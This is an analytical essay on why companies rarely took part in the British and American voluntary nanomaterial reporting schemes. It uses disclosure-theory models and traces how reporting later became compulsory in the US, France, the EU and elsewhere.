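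According to an influential argument in economics, voluntary reporting should work much better than it did in the nanomaterial schemes. The argument depends on assumptions that these schemes did not meet, and each unmet assumption helps explain why companies did not report.

### Why silence should look suspicious

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six. Buyers therefore assume the worst that is consistent with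 what they hear, and the seller does best by stating the true number.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose that companies' products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay a price equal to the score they expect. If every company is silent, buyers expect 50, so every company that scores above 50 gains by revealing its score. The companies still silent then average 25, so those above 25 reveal theirs too, and so on until only the worst company has nothing to gain by revealing its score.

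In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for "persuasion games", in which an interested party tries to sway a decision-maker by choosing which data to supply. His examples include a regulated firm and its regulator, so the argument extends in principle to Defra and EPA. The interested party discloses everything if communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect any withholding. In another version of the game, the interested party reports its most favourable data and withholds the rest.

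Grossman asked whether a law requiring disclosure adds anything to a law against lying. He concluded that it does not when disclosure is free and anyone can check it. If nanomaterials had met those conditions, governments would have had little need for a mandatory rule. In practice, sellers often do not disclose, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review, treats the reasons for this as one of its three main theoretical questions.

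### What happens when reporting has a cost?

A small cost is enough to stop the unravelling early. Suppose that revealing a score costs each of the same companies *c*, in the same units as the price. Buyers value silent companies at their average score.

Let *t* be the score at which a company is indifferent between reporting and silence. This company receives *t* − *c* if it reports and *t*/2 if it stays silent, because *t*/2 is the average score of the silent companies, which score between 0 and *t*. Setting these equal gives *t* = 2*c*, so every company that scores below 2*c* stays silent.

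| Cost of reporting | Companies that stay silent | Average score of silent companies | Average score of reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 20% | 10 | 60 |
| 25 | 50% | 25 | 75 |
| 40 | 80% | 40 | 90 |

The true average is 50 in every row. As the cost rises, fewer companies report and the reports become less representative. At a cost of 40, someone who read only the reports would think the typical product scored 90.

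The buyers in this example know how the silent group scores on average, but they can't tell the silent companies apart. If reporting costs 40, a company with a fairly good score of 79 stays silent and receives the same price as a company that scores zero. Silence is therefore weak evidence of danger when reporting is expensive.

This model covers anything a company loses by reporting, which for a nanomaterial company could be staff time, a trade secret or a regulator's unwelcome attention. These losses would differ from one company to the next. If they vary for reasons unrelated to safety, the reporters will be the companies that lose little by reporting, and their products need not be much safer than average.

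### When a company may have nothing to report

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not help a competitor. In his model, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing it.

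The protection can be large. Suppose that reporting is free, but only half of the companies, chosen at random, have tested their products, and the others cannot prove they have not. A silent company might then be an untested one, with an expected score of 50, or a tested one with a low score. Tested companies stay silent if they score below about 41, which is the average expected score of all silent companies. About 71 per cent of all companies then say nothing, and the reporters average about 71, compared with 50 for all companies.

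This ambiguity also gives companies less reason to test. If buyers assumed the worst about every silent company, they would value an untested company at zero, and testing would raise that value by 50 on average. If they value silent companies at 41, testing raises the value by about 17 on average, and many companies would not pay for an expensive study to gain that much.

American law may have weakened the motive further. A company had to send EPA any new study that revealed a substantial risk, as BASF did with its nanotube experiment. A manager who feared a bad result could avoid this duty by not testing.

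Some companies also had practical reasons for having no toxicity data. Groves, Frater and colleagues (2009) interviewed 15 companies with operations in Britain for *An examination of the nature and application among the nanotechnologies industries*, a study that Defra commissioned from Cardiff University. One company saw no point in paying for full toxicity tests until it could make its material to a consistent standard. Another could make ten different materials in one production run by changing the settings, and complained that outside laboratories were too slow and inflexible to test them. Companies like these would have had little to put in the toxicity section of a report.

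Defra asked companies to say when they were withholding data, but this could not remove the ambiguity, because only companies that had already decided to take part would answer.

### Why did a regulator's request carry so little weight?

In Grossman's market, a seller who stays silent loses money immediately, because buyers who suspect the worst pay less. Defra and EPA were not buyers, so they could not penalise silence this way. To penalise it themselves, they needed to know which companies handled nanomaterials, and neither had a complete list. Even with such a list, EPA could not order tests merely because a company had not replied.

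Customers in Britain could not see which companies had reported, which limited the pressure they could put on companies to take part. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering (2006) suggested that Defra publish a list of participants, so that consumers, retailers and investors could recognise companies that were developing the technology responsibly. They also warned that volunteers lose interest if they hear nothing back. Defra did not offer a public list in its response to the consultation.

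EPA named its participants unless they objected. This was a modest reward, since being listed showed only that a company had sent something. A company that reported one well-studied material received the same credit as one that disclosed everything it made.

The Cardiff interviews suggest that customers can influence companies by making specific demands. One small manufacturer developed materials without cadmium, a toxic metal, because its Japanese customers did not want heavy metals in their products. Groves and colleagues also found that small producers expected to have to meet the safety standards of the large companies they hoped to sell to. Neither government's scheme used this pressure from customers, for example by encouraging large buyers to ask whether their suppliers had reported.

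The economists Hotz and Xiao showed that market pressure may not lead a company to disclose its product's quality, even when disclosure is free and the quality is high. If buyers differ in what they want, better information can make them more sensitive to price, and the resulting competition lowers every rival's profits.

An interviewee in the food industry described a similar bind. Food companies could not discuss their work on nanotechnology without helping competitors, but if they said nothing, people would assume they were using it. The theory of unravelling depends on this kind of suspicion, but the interviewee thought it was too weak to outweigh the commercial risk of speaking.

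### Could the threat of regulation have changed the calculation?

A regulator, unlike a customer, may be able to impose something worse than the voluntary scheme. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator that offers a polluter a voluntary agreement while a mandatory law remains possible. The polluter compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by its chance of passing. If the law would cost a company £100,000, the company should accept an agreement that costs up to £30,000 when the law has a 30 per cent chance of passing, but only up to £3,000 when the chance is 3 per cent.

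Companies in the Cardiff study did think this way to some extent, seeing early attention to health and environmental risks partly as a way to prevent costly legislation. But the nanomaterial schemes differed from the bargain in the model in three ways that made the threat less effective.

In the model, a company that accepts the agreement escapes the law, but participants in the nanomaterial schemes got no such promise. EPA refused to exempt them from later reporting rules, and Defra said it intended to use their reports to decide what controls were needed. A company could reasonably fear that a report would make regulation more likely.

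In Britain, Defra also tied its threat of regulation to the wrong event. The two academies urged it to make the scheme mandatory "without delay" if participation proved poor, which would have given companies a reason to join. Defra said only that it would act quickly if it found during the two years that additional controls were needed. The scheme was one of its main ways of finding that out, so a company that didn't report helped limit the evidence for regulation.

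Finally, the companies had to act separately. An industry that can negotiate as a single body may accept a voluntary scheme to prevent a law. But when more than a hundred companies each decide alone, one more report barely affects the chance of legislation, so each company would rather leave the reporting to others. Trade associations can sometimes solve this problem, and two of them reported to EPA on behalf of their industries.

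A stronger threat of regulation would probably have raised participation, but it might not have improved the reports. A company that joins to avoid it wants the programme to look successful, and can help by sending a short, harmless report.

### Do volunteers differ from non-volunteers?

Studies of two older American programmes show that volunteers can differ from other companies in ways that do not appear in their own reports. Researchers in both cases had independent data on companies that had not volunteered.

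The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry in which companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Companies had wide choice over what to include, so they could report one successful project and leave out the rest of their business. In *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) compared what electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. As a group, participants reported reductions while their total emissions rose and those of non-participants fell. Joining had no significant effect on the change in participants' carbon intensity (emissions per unit of electricity) over time.

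The other programme is Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the main American chemical trade association adopted after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when a gas leak at a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the toxic chemical releases that factories must report. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

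These results conflict with the simplest disclosure model, in which the safest companies come forward. A likely explanation is that companies with poor records have more to gain from appearing responsible, particularly if nobody checks. Safe companies should therefore join first if a programme rewards proof of safety, but companies under suspicion may be the keenest to join if it rewards membership alone.

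Neither programme closely resembles the nanomaterial schemes. The registry invited companies to advertise their achievements, and Responsible Care was mainly a set of management practices. Defra and EPA asked for technical data about products, which gave companies less opportunity for public relations, especially in Britain. But the registry shows that a report can be accurate in every detail and still mislead, because the company chooses which part of its business to describe.

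### What reasons did companies give?

The evidence on companies' own reasons is British and comes from Defra's 2006 consultation, talks between Defra and industry in early 2007, and the Cardiff interviews published in 2009.

Respondents to the consultation raised confidentiality most often. Many said industry was very unlikely to submit anything that could help competitors if it became public, and several wanted a third party, such as a trade association, to collect the data. Defra accepted reports through third parties and promised secrecy. But when it asked industry for feedback after six months, companies raised confidentiality again, along with resources and uncertainty about the scheme's scope, according to Bergeson.

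A promise of secrecy could not remove the risk entirely. Defra told companies it would consult them if somebody requested their data under freedom of information law, but that did not guarantee it would refuse the request. In the Cardiff study, two companies expected intellectual property to cause problems for voluntary reporting schemes. One explained that small changes in production could greatly alter how a material behaved, so companies had to guard their methods closely. But Groves and colleagues noted that few interviewees discussed confidentiality. It may have mattered most to companies whose main asset was a process that others could copy.

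The burden of preparing a report is harder to assess. One respondent to the consultation thought the amount of data requested might put companies off, and suggested separating essential items from desirable ones. Other observers thought the burden was light. Gabriel Aeppli, director of the London Centre for Nanotechnology, said at the launch that paperwork "should not deter UK innovation" (Science Media Centre, *scientists respond to DEFRA’s nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme*).

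The same form can be a serious burden for a small company but trivial for a large one. EPA estimated that a Basic response would take 154 hours, or about four weeks' work for one person. A multinational has regulatory staff who do such work every day, while a company with five employees would have to take a scientist away from product development. One interviewee in the Cardiff study said that for a small company "a long timeframe is six months", which makes it hard to justify work with a distant and uncertain benefit.

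In 2008 Defra offered companies advice and site visits, which roughly tested whether the burden of reporting was keeping them out. Only two more submissions followed, so paperwork was probably not the main obstacle, though the scheme had only a few months left by then.

Uncertainty about definitions is a more mundane explanation. Respondents disagreed about whether the scheme should cover materials with one nanoscale dimension or at least two, and whether the upper limit should be 100 nanometres, 200 or none. Defra settled on a definition, but companies were still unsure about the scope six months after the launch. A manager who did not know whether a product qualified could easily decide that it did not, and faced no penalty for being wrong.

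Many respondents also could not see how Defra would use the data or how their reports would affect later controls. Defra replied that government scientists and expert committees would compare the data with public research. That comparison would have helped the government, but it gave individual companies little in return.

These sources have obvious weaknesses. The consultation took place before anyone had declined to report, and the Cardiff interviews were about corporate social responsibility in general. Companies may also have cited confidentiality when they did not consider the scheme important. American companies' reasons are even less clear, because EPA's interim report does not explain why most of the companies EPA approached did not take part. EPA wrote that it had learned from other countries that voluntary programmes need confidentiality, outreach and deadlines. It provided all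 three, and most companies still did not report.

### Did reporting create legal trouble?

American companies had another reason for caution, because a voluntary report could reveal that they had broken the law. Makers of new chemicals normally had to notify EPA in advance under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and EPA identified 18 materials in the submissions that might count as new.

By September 2008, companies had submitted information to the programme on 52 different chemicals, of which EPA treated 34 as existing and 18 as new or probably new. The legal status of more than a third was therefore in question.

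The 18 companies had not necessarily broken the law. Some of the materials were still in research and development, for which the act has exemptions, and some companies may already have filed notices. Several submissions did not fully identify the material. EPA stressed that its labels relied on the best available information and were not regulatory decisions. It had also found that manufacturers were confused about carbon nanotubes, and it published its explicit notice on the nanotubes' status only three months after the deadline for Basic reports.

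EPA followed up with several companies about missing notices. The law blog Technology Law Source (2009) wrote that several participants should be relieved that the interim report did not represent official policy, and that it "remains to be seen" whether EPA would take enforcement action.

The follow-up was one of the programme's better results for public safety, but it also gave companies a reason not to report. A competitor with the same material that had ignored the invitation would not have attracted this attention. EPA could have reduced this disincentive by promising leniency to companies that came forward with late notices.

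It is unclear how many companies the risk deterred. At least eight of the 29 reporters named carbon nanotubes or fullerenes among their materials, so it did not deter everyone. The interim report, which made the 18 materials public, appeared in January 2009, after nearly all participants had reported. Only a few companies joined afterwards, but participation had been slowing before then. Any deterrent effect would have been strongest for companies that knew they had missed a required notice, the ones a regulator would most like to hear from.

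### Who reported?

EPA's list of participants does not give company sizes, but many of the names are familiar. Of the 29 reporters in December 2008, 11 were large chemical or industrial groups, including BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont and General Electric. Another 14 were smaller or more specialised companies, such as Nanophase Technologies, Nantero and Unidym. Two were trade associations, and two kept their names confidential.

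Some small companies therefore did report, though they might not have if cost had decided everything. But the list cannot show whether small companies were less likely to report than large ones, because nobody knew how many small companies handled nanomaterials. For instance, if there were 20 large producers and 200 small ones, 11 reports from large producers and 14 from small ones would mean that 55 per cent of the large producers took part and 7 per cent of the small ones.

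British evidence on a related kind of disclosure suggests that company size matters. Groves and colleagues looked for online statements about health, safety, environmental and other responsibilities from 78 companies involved in nanotechnology. They found none from 86 per cent of micro-companies, the smallest firms, or from 73 per cent of small and medium-sized ones. Larger companies published more statements, and more specific ones.

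A more noticeable gap on EPA's list is the lack of companies that use nanomaterials in finished goods. EPA had invited them too, but most of the named participants made or supplied the materials, and none was a clothing or sports-goods company. Suppliers may know what their customers do with a powder, but they are less likely to know how much of it escapes when somebody washes a shirt or sands a painted wall.

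Several of the largest contributors had unusually low reporting costs. DuPont had a finished risk assessment to send, Strem had its catalogue, and the carbon black and silica associations had plenty of existing research. This fits the cost model, but it implies that the reports overrepresent materials somebody had already described or studied. A new material from a company with no regulatory staff was less likely to appear.

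### Were the reported materials safer?

The companies that reported could plausibly have had either safer or more hazardous materials than those that stayed out. Companies with reassuring test results had more to gain from reporting, as Grossman's argument implies, and those with unnotified chemicals or worrying results had more to lose. But large companies under public scrutiny may have joined to protect their reputations, whatever the hazards of their materials, as the more polluting chemical companies did with Responsible Care.

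Silence did not necessarily mean carelessness either. Although most of the smaller firms in the Cardiff study published nothing about their responsibilities, most of the companies interviewed said they took precautions at work, such as handling powders in fume hoods or keeping particles in liquid. One company, which described itself as Britain's largest maker of dry nanoparticles, said the air in its plant contained far fewer particles than a busy London street. These were the companies' own accounts, and firms that agree to an interview about responsibility may be more careful than most.

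Measuring how the hazards of reported and unreported materials differed would require toxicity data on both. EPA had very little data on the reported materials and, by definition, no submissions on the unreported ones. Suppose 1,000 nanomaterials were on the market, companies reported 100 of them, and tests later found 10 of those 100 to be hazardous. The hazardous share of the reported materials would be 10 per cent, but the share for the whole market could be anything from 1 per cent, if all 900 unreported materials were safe, to 91 per cent, if all of them were hazardous. More detailed reports from the same volunteers would not narrow that range. A regulator would have to test a sample of the unreported materials or require their makers to supply data.

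## How did voluntary nanomaterial reporting become a legal duty?

The United States took almost nine years to move from voluntary to compulsory reporting. EPA launched its voluntary programme on 28 January 2008, and on 12 January 2017 it published a final rule requiring companies to report. France and Canada also made reporting compulsory, apparently without a comparable voluntary scheme first. Britain, which tried a voluntary scheme before anyone else, does not appear to have created a legal duty to report. So a legal duty did not depend on a voluntary scheme failing first, and did not always follow when one failed.

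### Why did the American rule take so long?

In November 2005, EPA's advisers called for compulsory rules as a backstop to the voluntary programme and to give companies a reason to join it. *Comments on EPA's "Concept Paper for the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program"* (Denison, 2007) says EPA told the advisers that year that it had already begun work on the rules. But the plan EPA published in July 2007 gave no sign of this work, and Denison's organisation withdrew its support for the Basic part of the programme.

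Other commenters also asked EPA to regulate first, or at least at the same time. EPA replied in its launch notice that it would keep considering when to use its legal powers, and that the reports from the first six months would be "a factor" in the decision. In effect, EPA put off regulating until it had tried the voluntary programme.

After the results came in, EPA said in its January 2009 interim report that it would consider a reporting rule under section 8(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act to fill gaps in what it knew about production, uses and exposure. It would also consider a testing rule under section 4, because so few companies had volunteered for new tests.

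By late 2010 EPA had plans for three rules:

- a reporting rule for nanoscale versions of existing chemicals;
- a "significant new use" rule, under which companies would have to notify EPA before putting a nanomaterial to a new use;
- a testing rule for certain nanomaterials.

EPA sent the draft reporting rule to the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews proposed regulations, on 22 November 2010 (Bergeson, 2010, *EPA Submits Proposed TSCA Section 8(a) Reporting Rule for Nanoscale Materials*). It sent the new-use rule that month too, and both stayed there for almost four years. On 6 October 2014, EPA replaced them with a new draft that kept the reporting duty and dropped the new-use rule, according to the legal news site JD Supra. EPA never sent the testing rule to the White House. Denison (2014) wrote in *A hint of movement in the Super Slo-Mo that is nanoregulation*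 that EPA had reportedly held it back because the other two were stuck.

EPA put the reporting rule out for public comment on 6 April 2015. It issued the final version in January 2017, then postponed the effective date from May to August because the requirements were complex and it had not yet published its guidance. Companies already making nanomaterials had until 14 August 2018 to report, according to the law firm Wiley's *EPA Delays TSCA Nanoscale Reporting Rule and Issues Draft Guidance*. The first legally binding deadline therefore came more than ten years after the voluntary programme launched.

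| Stage | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Launch of the voluntary programme to interim report | 12 months |
| Interim report to first drafts at the White House | 22 months |
| First White House review | 46 months |
| Second White House review | 6 months |
| Public proposal to final rule | 21 months |

The two White House reviews took up 52 of these 107 months, or nearly half.

It is less clear why the first review lasted so long. Denison relayed "the word on the street" that the strongest resistance came from officials whose job was to promote nanotechnology, and who supposedly feared that even a duty to report existing data would stigmatise the industry. This is hearsay from a campaigner who wanted the rule, although he noted that reviews by the National Academy of Sciences had also raised the potential conflict between promoting the technology and policing it. The eventual proposal fits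 his account. In it, EPA repeatedly assured readers that it was not treating nanomaterials as harmful, and that small size was not in itself a sign of hazard.

Companies also resisted. EDF reported that industry commenters on the 2015 proposal asked EPA to abandon it, start again, delay it or exempt most of the materials they made. But most of the delay had already happened by 2015.

### What did the final rule require?

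EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) applied to companies that make, import or process certain solid materials with particles of 1 to 100 nanometres. It covered a material only if the small size gave it a new property and that property was one of the reasons for making it at that size. It excluded materials in which such particles made up less than 1 per cent of the weight.

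Companies had to report each material's identity, production volume, manufacturing methods, uses, exposure and releases, along with any health and safety information they had. The duty covered whatever a company knew or could reasonably find out. For instance, a processor that did not know a powder's particle size was expected to ask its supplier, but did not have to run tests.

Each company had to report only once for each "discrete form" of a chemical. EPA therefore had to decide when two powders were different enough to need separate reports, a question that had made its earlier coverage figures hard to interpret. A material counted as a new form if a company changed its process to alter the material's size or properties, and both its average particle size and at least one of four safety-related properties, such as surface area per gram, then shifted by more than seven standard deviations.

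EPA gave the example of a powder with a surface area of 50 square metres per gram and a standard deviation of 5. The threshold for a separate form was 50 + (7 × 5), or 85 square metres per gram. EPA set it this high so that ordinary variation between batches would not trigger new reports. A different coating or engineered shape also made a separate form.

For new forms, companies had to report at least 135 days before production or, if they decided to produce later than that, within 30 days of deciding. Several commenters complained that this amounted to new-chemical review. EPA answered that companies could start production before the 135 days had passed, so the rule gave the agency advance notice but no power of approval.

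The main exemptions were:

- companies with annual sales below $11 million;
- small quantities made solely for research and development;
- various biological materials, films formed on surfaces, and substances that dissolve completely into ions;
- materials that the company had already covered in a new-chemical notice since 2005.

Companies that had joined the voluntary programme did not have to repeat information they had already sent. This was a small reward, since they still had to supply anything missing and report their other materials.

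Denison and McCormick (2017), in *At last*, welcomed the rule but criticised several of its gaps. They argued that surface films can wear away and release particles, and that clumps larger than 100 nanometres, which the rule left out, can break apart. Many of the materials in the voluntary reports were still in development, so the research exemption meant that the compulsory rule required less in this respect than some volunteers had already given.

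Still, EPA expected far more reports than it had received under the voluntary programme, in which 31 companies and associations covered 132 materials. EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review* (2015) assumed that 295 companies would file 1,823 reports in the first three years. That estimate was for the proposed rule, which would have exempted only companies with sales below $4 million.

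Like the Basic part of the voluntary programme, the rule did not require any company to produce new data, and the In-Depth part had no compulsory version.

The reporting duty continued after the first round of reports. Before its approval to collect the information expired in September 2024, EPA sought to renew it.

### Did other governments try volunteers first?

In early 2009 Denison argued that other governments had watched the British and American schemes fail and concluded that reporting had to be compulsory. The dates only partly support this. The French government proposed a reporting law in early January 2009, at about the time EPA published its interim report. By June 2008, before the first American reports were due, Canada had told the OECD that it planned a compulsory survey. Neither government could have been reacting to the final American figures, though both could have seen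 how few British companies had responded.

France went furthest in making reporting mandatory. The proposal that Denison described would have required anyone who made, imported or sold nanoparticles to report their identity, quantity and uses periodically. The register that followed opened in 2013 and requires annual declarations from companies handling as little as 100 grams a year. The American rule required only one report for each form of a nanomaterial and exempted small companies whatever they produced. The French register was the main source for Ricardo Energy & Environment's *Support for 3rd regulatory review on nanomaterials* (2016), which estimated releases of nanomaterials across Europe.

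California acted faster but more narrowly. On 22 January 2009, its Department of Toxic Substances Control wrote to several dozen companies, universities and laboratories that made or imported carbon nanotubes in the state. They had a year to report how they detected nanotubes in workplaces and the environment, what they knew about how nanotubes move through the environment, and other relevant information. The state used an existing law, so it did not need a new rule for nanomaterials. It could also write to each producer because it asked about only one type of material.

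Canada planned a broader survey of companies that had made or imported more than one kilogram of any nanomaterial in 2008. Denison expected the official notice in February 2009, but in May 2010 GAO still described the survey as a plan. The government issued a compulsory survey in July 2015, which covered 206 named materials and raised the threshold to 100 kilograms. Canada does not appear to have run a voluntary scheme like the American one, yet it also took more than six years to put its plan into effect.

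Denmark is closer to the American pattern. It ran a voluntary survey of companies, and Denison wrote in 2007 that the response was too limited to be worth publishing. The OECD later recorded a moderate response to a Danish survey, but this may have been a different one. In 2014 Denmark created a compulsory register of consumer products containing nanomaterials. Belgium and Sweden later set up registers too.

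The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, already required companies to register substances they made or imported in quantities of a tonne or more a year. The requirement covered nanomaterials, but the law did not mention them. Matrix Insight's *A Study to support the Impact Assessment of relevant regulatory options* (2014), written for the European Commission, found that some companies sent registrations with too little evidence of safety, and that others may not have registered their nanomaterials at all. In the Commission's public consultation, 68 per cent of respondents called the requirements for nanomaterials "unclear" and another 18 per cent called them "very unclear".

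Matrix Insight scored six options for the Commission, and clarifying the legal requirements came first. "Soft law", meaning non-binding measures such as official communications, came fifth, ahead only of making no change. In 2018 the Commission amended REACH to require specific information on each nanoform, or set of similar nanoforms, of a registered substance from January 2020. The amendment corrected a vague legal duty rather than a weak voluntary scheme.

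| Place | Compulsory reporting | Voluntary scheme first? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | One-time rule, 2017 | Yes, 2008–2009 |
| Denmark | Product register, 2014 | A survey |
| France | Annual register, 2013 | No comparable scheme known |
| California | Request for nanotube data, 2009 | No state scheme known |
| Canada | One-time survey, 2015 | No comparable scheme known |
| European Union | Nanoform rules in REACH, 2020 | No, an unclear legal duty |
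| Britain | No national scheme known | Yes, 2006–2008 |

### What happened in Britain?

For a time Britain seemed likely to follow its voluntary scheme with a compulsory one. In September 2007, a year before the scheme closed, Denison noted that the government was already anticipating "compulsory measures". But in 2010 GAO still listed Britain among the countries that had chosen a voluntary approach, and Defra does not appear to have created a register afterwards.

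Britain may have waited because it was then a member of the European Union, which sets most chemicals policy for its members. A British government could reasonably have preferred to wait for changes to REACH, but membership did not force it to. France, Denmark and Belgium were also members, and they set up their own registers. Defra's original objection, that it lacked the evidence to justify compulsion, may have mattered more, since the 11 submissions added little evidence.

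British companies eventually came under a legal duty. The nanoform requirements took effect while Britain was still applying EU law, and Britain kept them in its own version of REACH after leaving the EU. But they apply only to substances that a company makes or imports at a rate of at least a tonne a year, whereas Defra's scheme had no minimum. A small British producer of an unusual nanomaterial, the kind of company Defra knew least about, could still fall outside the duty.

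### Did the voluntary stage delay regulation or prepare for it?

Denison thought the American programme had wasted time. He had warned in 2007 that running it before starting work on rules would increase the odds of harmful materials becoming widespread before EPA understood the problem. But EPA said in its interim report that the programme had taught it how to structure reporting requirements and what policy questions they would raise.

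By a rough estimate, the voluntary stage delayed the final rule by a little over three years, less than the White House reviews did. EPA received the advisers' proposal in November 2005 but did not commit even to considering a reporting rule until January 2009, 38 months later. If it had begun considering a rule in 2005 and every later step had taken just as long, the final rule would have appeared in about November 2013. The estimate is uncertain because a rule drafted earlier might have met more or less resistance. Canada's slow progress also suggests that skipping the voluntary stage would not have guaranteed a quick result.

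EPA's proposed rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2015), shows most clearly what EPA learned from the programme. EPA planned to require the same information it had requested from volunteers, on a slightly modified version of the same form. The programme had let EPA try out these questions, but EPA had drafted them before any company reported, basing the voluntary form on its existing form for new chemicals. The similar forms are therefore only limited evidence that the programme prepared EPA for the rule.

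The programme was more useful in deciding which companies to ask. Under EPA's usual definition, a company with sales of up to $40 million could count as small, and so be exempt from reporting, if it made no more than 100,000 pounds of a substance a year at any one site. But EPA had already reviewed more than 200 nanomaterials through the voluntary programme and new-chemical notices, and at least 170 of them had volumes below 22,000 pounds. The usual definition would have exempted many of the companies EPA most wanted to hear from, so EPA dropped the volume test and judged size by sales alone.

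The long submissions on silica and carbon black gave EPA what it called an overview of the entire industry, but not information on individual nanomaterials. In the final rule, EPA therefore rejected the argument that such materials were already well understood and should be exempt, and it required each company to report on its own materials.

The official documents give the gaps in the voluntary programme (NMSP) as the reason for the rule. EPA wrote in the proposal that it was acting "to address some of the data needs identified in the NMSP interim report", and again cited its estimate of about 10 per cent coverage. This explains the rule's purpose but not why it took so long. An agency also has an interest in presenting a disappointing programme as a step towards something better.

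EPA also did not legally need to show that voluntary reporting had failed. Section 8(a) lets it demand any reports it "may reasonably require". Some companies argued in 2015 that this power was much narrower, but EPA rejected their reading in the final rule, saying it had always interpreted the section broadly. The 10 per cent figure may have helped EPA persuade the White House and the public, but the agency could have proposed a similar rule in 2006 without it.

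EPA could have learned most of the useful lessons under the advisers' plan too. The reports that revealed small production volumes arrived mainly in 2008, early enough to change a rule already in draft. Drafting the rule while the voluntary program ran would have let EPA learn from volunteers without waiting for them, and would have made the threat of regulation more credible to companies deciding whether to report.

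Britain's experience fits less well with the idea that voluntary schemes prepare the way for regulation. Defra learned earlier than EPA, and just as clearly, that few companies would volunteer, but it did not make reporting a legal duty.

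## Did mandatory nanomaterial reporting produce better information?

Mandatory reporting produced many more reports in France, fewer than officials expected in the European Union, and surprisingly few in the United States. It did less to improve the quality of the information. Early French declarations contained few usable measurements, and German authorities found gaps in many EU registrations. The EPA has published too little about the American reports for outsiders to judge their quality.

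### France

The French register, R-Nano, received declarations from more companies in six months than the British and American voluntary schemes did in their entire runs. By 30 June 2013, more than 930 manufacturers, importers and distributors had filed 3,409 declarations, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules*. About 670 of the companies were French. The later figures below come from *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026), by the environment ministry's risk-prevention directorate (DGPR).

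| Year | French declarants | Declarations, including foreign ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 670 | 3,409 |
| 2014 | 1,490 | 10,417 |
| 2015 | 1,518 | 14,583 |
| 2020 | 1,195 | 10,871 |
| 2024 | 1,096 | 8,585 |
| 2025 | 1,092 | 9,799 |

These totals overstate the number of materials, because most declarants are distributors and a powder that passes through five companies can generate five declarations. The French declarations for 2025 covered 188 categories of substance, still far more than the 58 chemicals American volunteers had reported by December 2008.

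The number of French declarants fell by 27 per cent between 2014 and 2025, and the declared tonnage fell by 14 per cent. Companies may be using fewer nanomaterials, or some may have stopped declaring them. Checking this would require a separate list of the nanomaterials on the French market, but the register is the closest thing to such a list.

A voluntary project in the same country suggests that the legal duty made a difference. Santé publique France, the national public health agency, ended EpiNano, a scheme to monitor the health of workers exposed to nanomaterials, after struggling to recruit workplaces and collect data. The agency attributed these problems partly to the lack of any regulation obliging or encouraging employers to take part. It also blamed the complicated logistics, so a legal duty alone might not have been enough.

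But for most materials, the declarations gave the government little more than a name and a tonnage. ANSES, the health and safety agency that runs the register, examined the 52,000 declarations it received between 2013 and 2017. Its report *Nanomaterials* (2020) found that 90 per cent of the data on characteristics such as size, surface area and surface charge were unusable, and that only 10 per cent of the declarations correctly described how companies used the material.

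ANSES blamed the flexibility it had given companies to help them get started, which let them answer "information unavailable" when asked about a substance's identity. From January 2022, companies at the top of the supply chain could no longer give that answer in several fields.

The change helped only partly. ANSES's *Note d’appui scientifique et technique* (2026) examined 10,097 declarations from 2022 and found that 27 per cent had no figure for surface area. Many of the figures that companies did supply were implausible. The 27 per cent can't be compared directly with the earlier 90 per cent, which covered several characteristics and counted bad data as well as missing data.

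The register also contains no toxicity studies. French law lets the government ask declarants for data on toxicity and exposure, but DGPR wrote in January 2026 that it had never done so. France has therefore collected less hazard information through its compulsory register than the American volunteers supplied.

Even so, public bodies have requested data from the register more than 28 times, for purposes that include studying construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide. Ricardo Energy & Environment used the register to estimate that 183 tonnes of titanium dioxide were released to air in Europe in 2015. The estimate has an uncertainty factor of seven, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 26 to 1,300 tonnes. Nobody could have attempted even this very rough estimate with Britain's 11 submissions.

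### The European Union

When the REACH requirements for nanoforms took effect on 1 January 2020, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) expected updated registrations for about 300 substances. It based this on the French and Belgian registers and a catalogue of cosmetic ingredients, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Urges Companies to Provide More Data on Nanoforms* (2020). Far fewer arrived:

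| Date | Submissions | Substances | Share of the 300 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2020 | 86 | 34 | 11% |
| 24 February 2020 | 95 | 36 | 12% |
| November 2020 | 157 | 60 | 20% |

The first and last rows come from the Nanotechnology Industries Association, a trade group that summarised ECHA's reports for its members. Both rows cover only the first year, and companies may have caught up since.

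The shortfall was probably smaller than it looks. The REACH tonnage threshold is far higher than the French one, so some of the expected substances may not have needed registering. The estimate of 300 was also uncertain. ECHA had put the number at 375 in June 2020 before revising it, and earlier market estimates had ranged from 200 to 2,000. If only 200 substances were on the market in nanoform, the 60 registered by November would be 30 per cent of them.

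About 45 per cent of early submissions failed ECHA's completeness check, for reasons including missing paperwork and poor justification for grouping several nanoforms together. By November, 140 of the 157 submissions were complete. Companies can evidently provide complete information when an agency rejects blank fields, which the French register did not do in its early years.

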